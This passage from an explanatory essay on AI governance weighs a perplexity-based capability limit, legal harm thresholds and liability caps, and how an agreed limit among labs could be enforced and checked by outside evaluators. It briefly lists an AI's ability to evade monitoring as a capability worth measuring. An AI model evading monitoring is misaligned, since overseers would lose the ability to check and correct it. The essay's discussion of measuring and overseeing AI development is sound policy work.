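A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a lab can shift its score by changing how it trains or tests a model. The third is that a limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic also points out that labs held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

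These objections are strong against using perplexity alone but weaker against using it as one of several measures, which is close to what both companies want. Pachocki's proposal allowed for other measurements, and Kaplan would add general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Choosing where to set the limit is harder. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit on each model's ability also does not restrict how many copies people may run.

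### Thresholds and caps in law

Some AI laws set a minimum size for the harms they cover, which a reader could mistake for a maximum. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which it defines partly by size. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition has no upper limit, so an incident that killed 60 people would meet it just as one that killed 6 million would.

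A liability cap sets a maximum only on what somebody has to pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability for a single accident, now to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond that. Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would be liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit, without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance.

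Such a cap makes the risk easier to insure, and compulsory insurance would provide some money to pay victims. But the cap, like the limit on an insurance policy, does not reduce the damage. If it is far below the possible loss, it also weakens the developer's financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

### Why an agreed limit needs enforcement

Rock breaks under a strong enough earthquake wave, and nobody has to enforce that limit. A limit on AI capability works only if somebody can detect a violation and stop it, and a lab that breaks the limit may gain an advantage over those that comply. According to Constantin, OpenAI says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

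The November proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, but it is fair to say that no limits currently bind anyone. Pachocki had gone further in September, calling for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*).

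Outside checks are possible but still limited. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Evaluators with that access could check a limit without publishing the evidence, but only at labs that let them in.

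The limit is harder to enforce on developers who never signed the agreement. In an earlier post, *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Their reasons were that the cost of building it falls every year and the number of developers is growing rapidly. An agreement among today's leading labs could therefore hold for several years and then fail when a developer outside it can afford to train a model above the limit.
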